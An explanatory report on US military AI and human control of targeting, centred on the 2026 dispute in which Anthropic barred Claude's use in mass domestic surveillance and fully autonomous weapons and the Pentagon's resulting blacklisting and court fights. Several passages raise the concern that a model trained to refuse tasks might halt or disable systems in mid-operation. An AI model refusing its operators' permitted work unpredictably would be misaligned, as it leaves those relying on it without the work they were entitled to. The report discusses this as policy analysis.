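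Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised in June 2026 to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV. He was announcing a network of AI agents that would bring commanders better information faster, so his promise concerned planning tools still being built, not munitions in flight. It could describe either a system in which an officer approves each target or one in which the officer approves a type of target and an area. The directive also uses the word "judgment", but applies it to the use of force and does not guarantee it for *every* targeting decision.

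General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, has said more about the need for these weapons than about how to control them. Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026) reports that in April he expected them to become a "key and essential part of everything we do". *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September he warned that autonomous systems would hunt American troops. Neither article quotes him on who must approve an attack, so he doesn't clearly belong in any of the three groups.

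Caine's example also shows how loosely officials use "autonomous". He described drones in Ukraine that use computer vision to keep flying towards their targets after the link fails. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous if an operator chose the target first. Caine wants speed because he expects the side that sees, decides and acts first to have the advantage. That argument supports automating many steps, but it is weaker for loitering munitions.

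Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, spoke much more plainly about the tests then under way in Crimea. He said which decision the machine makes, and he did not claim that a rule governs the tests. Officials have an incentive to exaggerate human control, so his admission is easier to believe than most assurances, although he also had a reason to advertise Ukrainian technology.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

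Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to make a human in the loop a condition of sale, not just a promise. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon later asked the companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its terms but refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons.

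Anthropic's main stated reason was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI models were not reliable enough to power them. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he also had ethical concerns, including the danger of unchecked government use of armed drones.

The Pentagon objected mainly on the ground of authority, with Hegseth telling the Senate that Anthropic's terms would be "like Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at". Government lawyers also raised a practical concern. They said the restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

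The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon. If a human was in the loop on every decision, as Hegseth testified, the restriction on weapons would not have affected anything his forces were doing at the time. It would have mattered later, because American policy allows autonomous weapons and "all lawful purposes" therefore includes them. The Pentagon wanted to keep that option and decide for itself when to use it.

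Hegseth's comparison is only partly fair. Anthropic was not choosing targets, and a manufacturer may refuse to supply a product for a use it considers unsafe. But a model trained to refuse certain tasks, unlike an aircraft, might do so in the middle of a battle. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model. The courts have had to decide whether it is also a reason to blacklist the company.

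On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. On 9 March Anthropic challenged this in two courts because the government relied on two statutes.

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran at the time, which makes the alleged danger harder to believe. In August, Lin ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless". The government maintained that it acted because Anthropic rejected its contract terms, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

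On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the statute depends on what a company does, not why. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add others. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, but the majority thought that training the model and supplying updates gave the company enough influence.

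The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work, though the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among the request's supporters (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

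On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

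A victory for Anthropic would protect companies from this kind of blacklisting when they refuse to supply AI for autonomous weapons. But it would not require a person to approve any attack, and the Pentagon could still put another company's model in those weapons.
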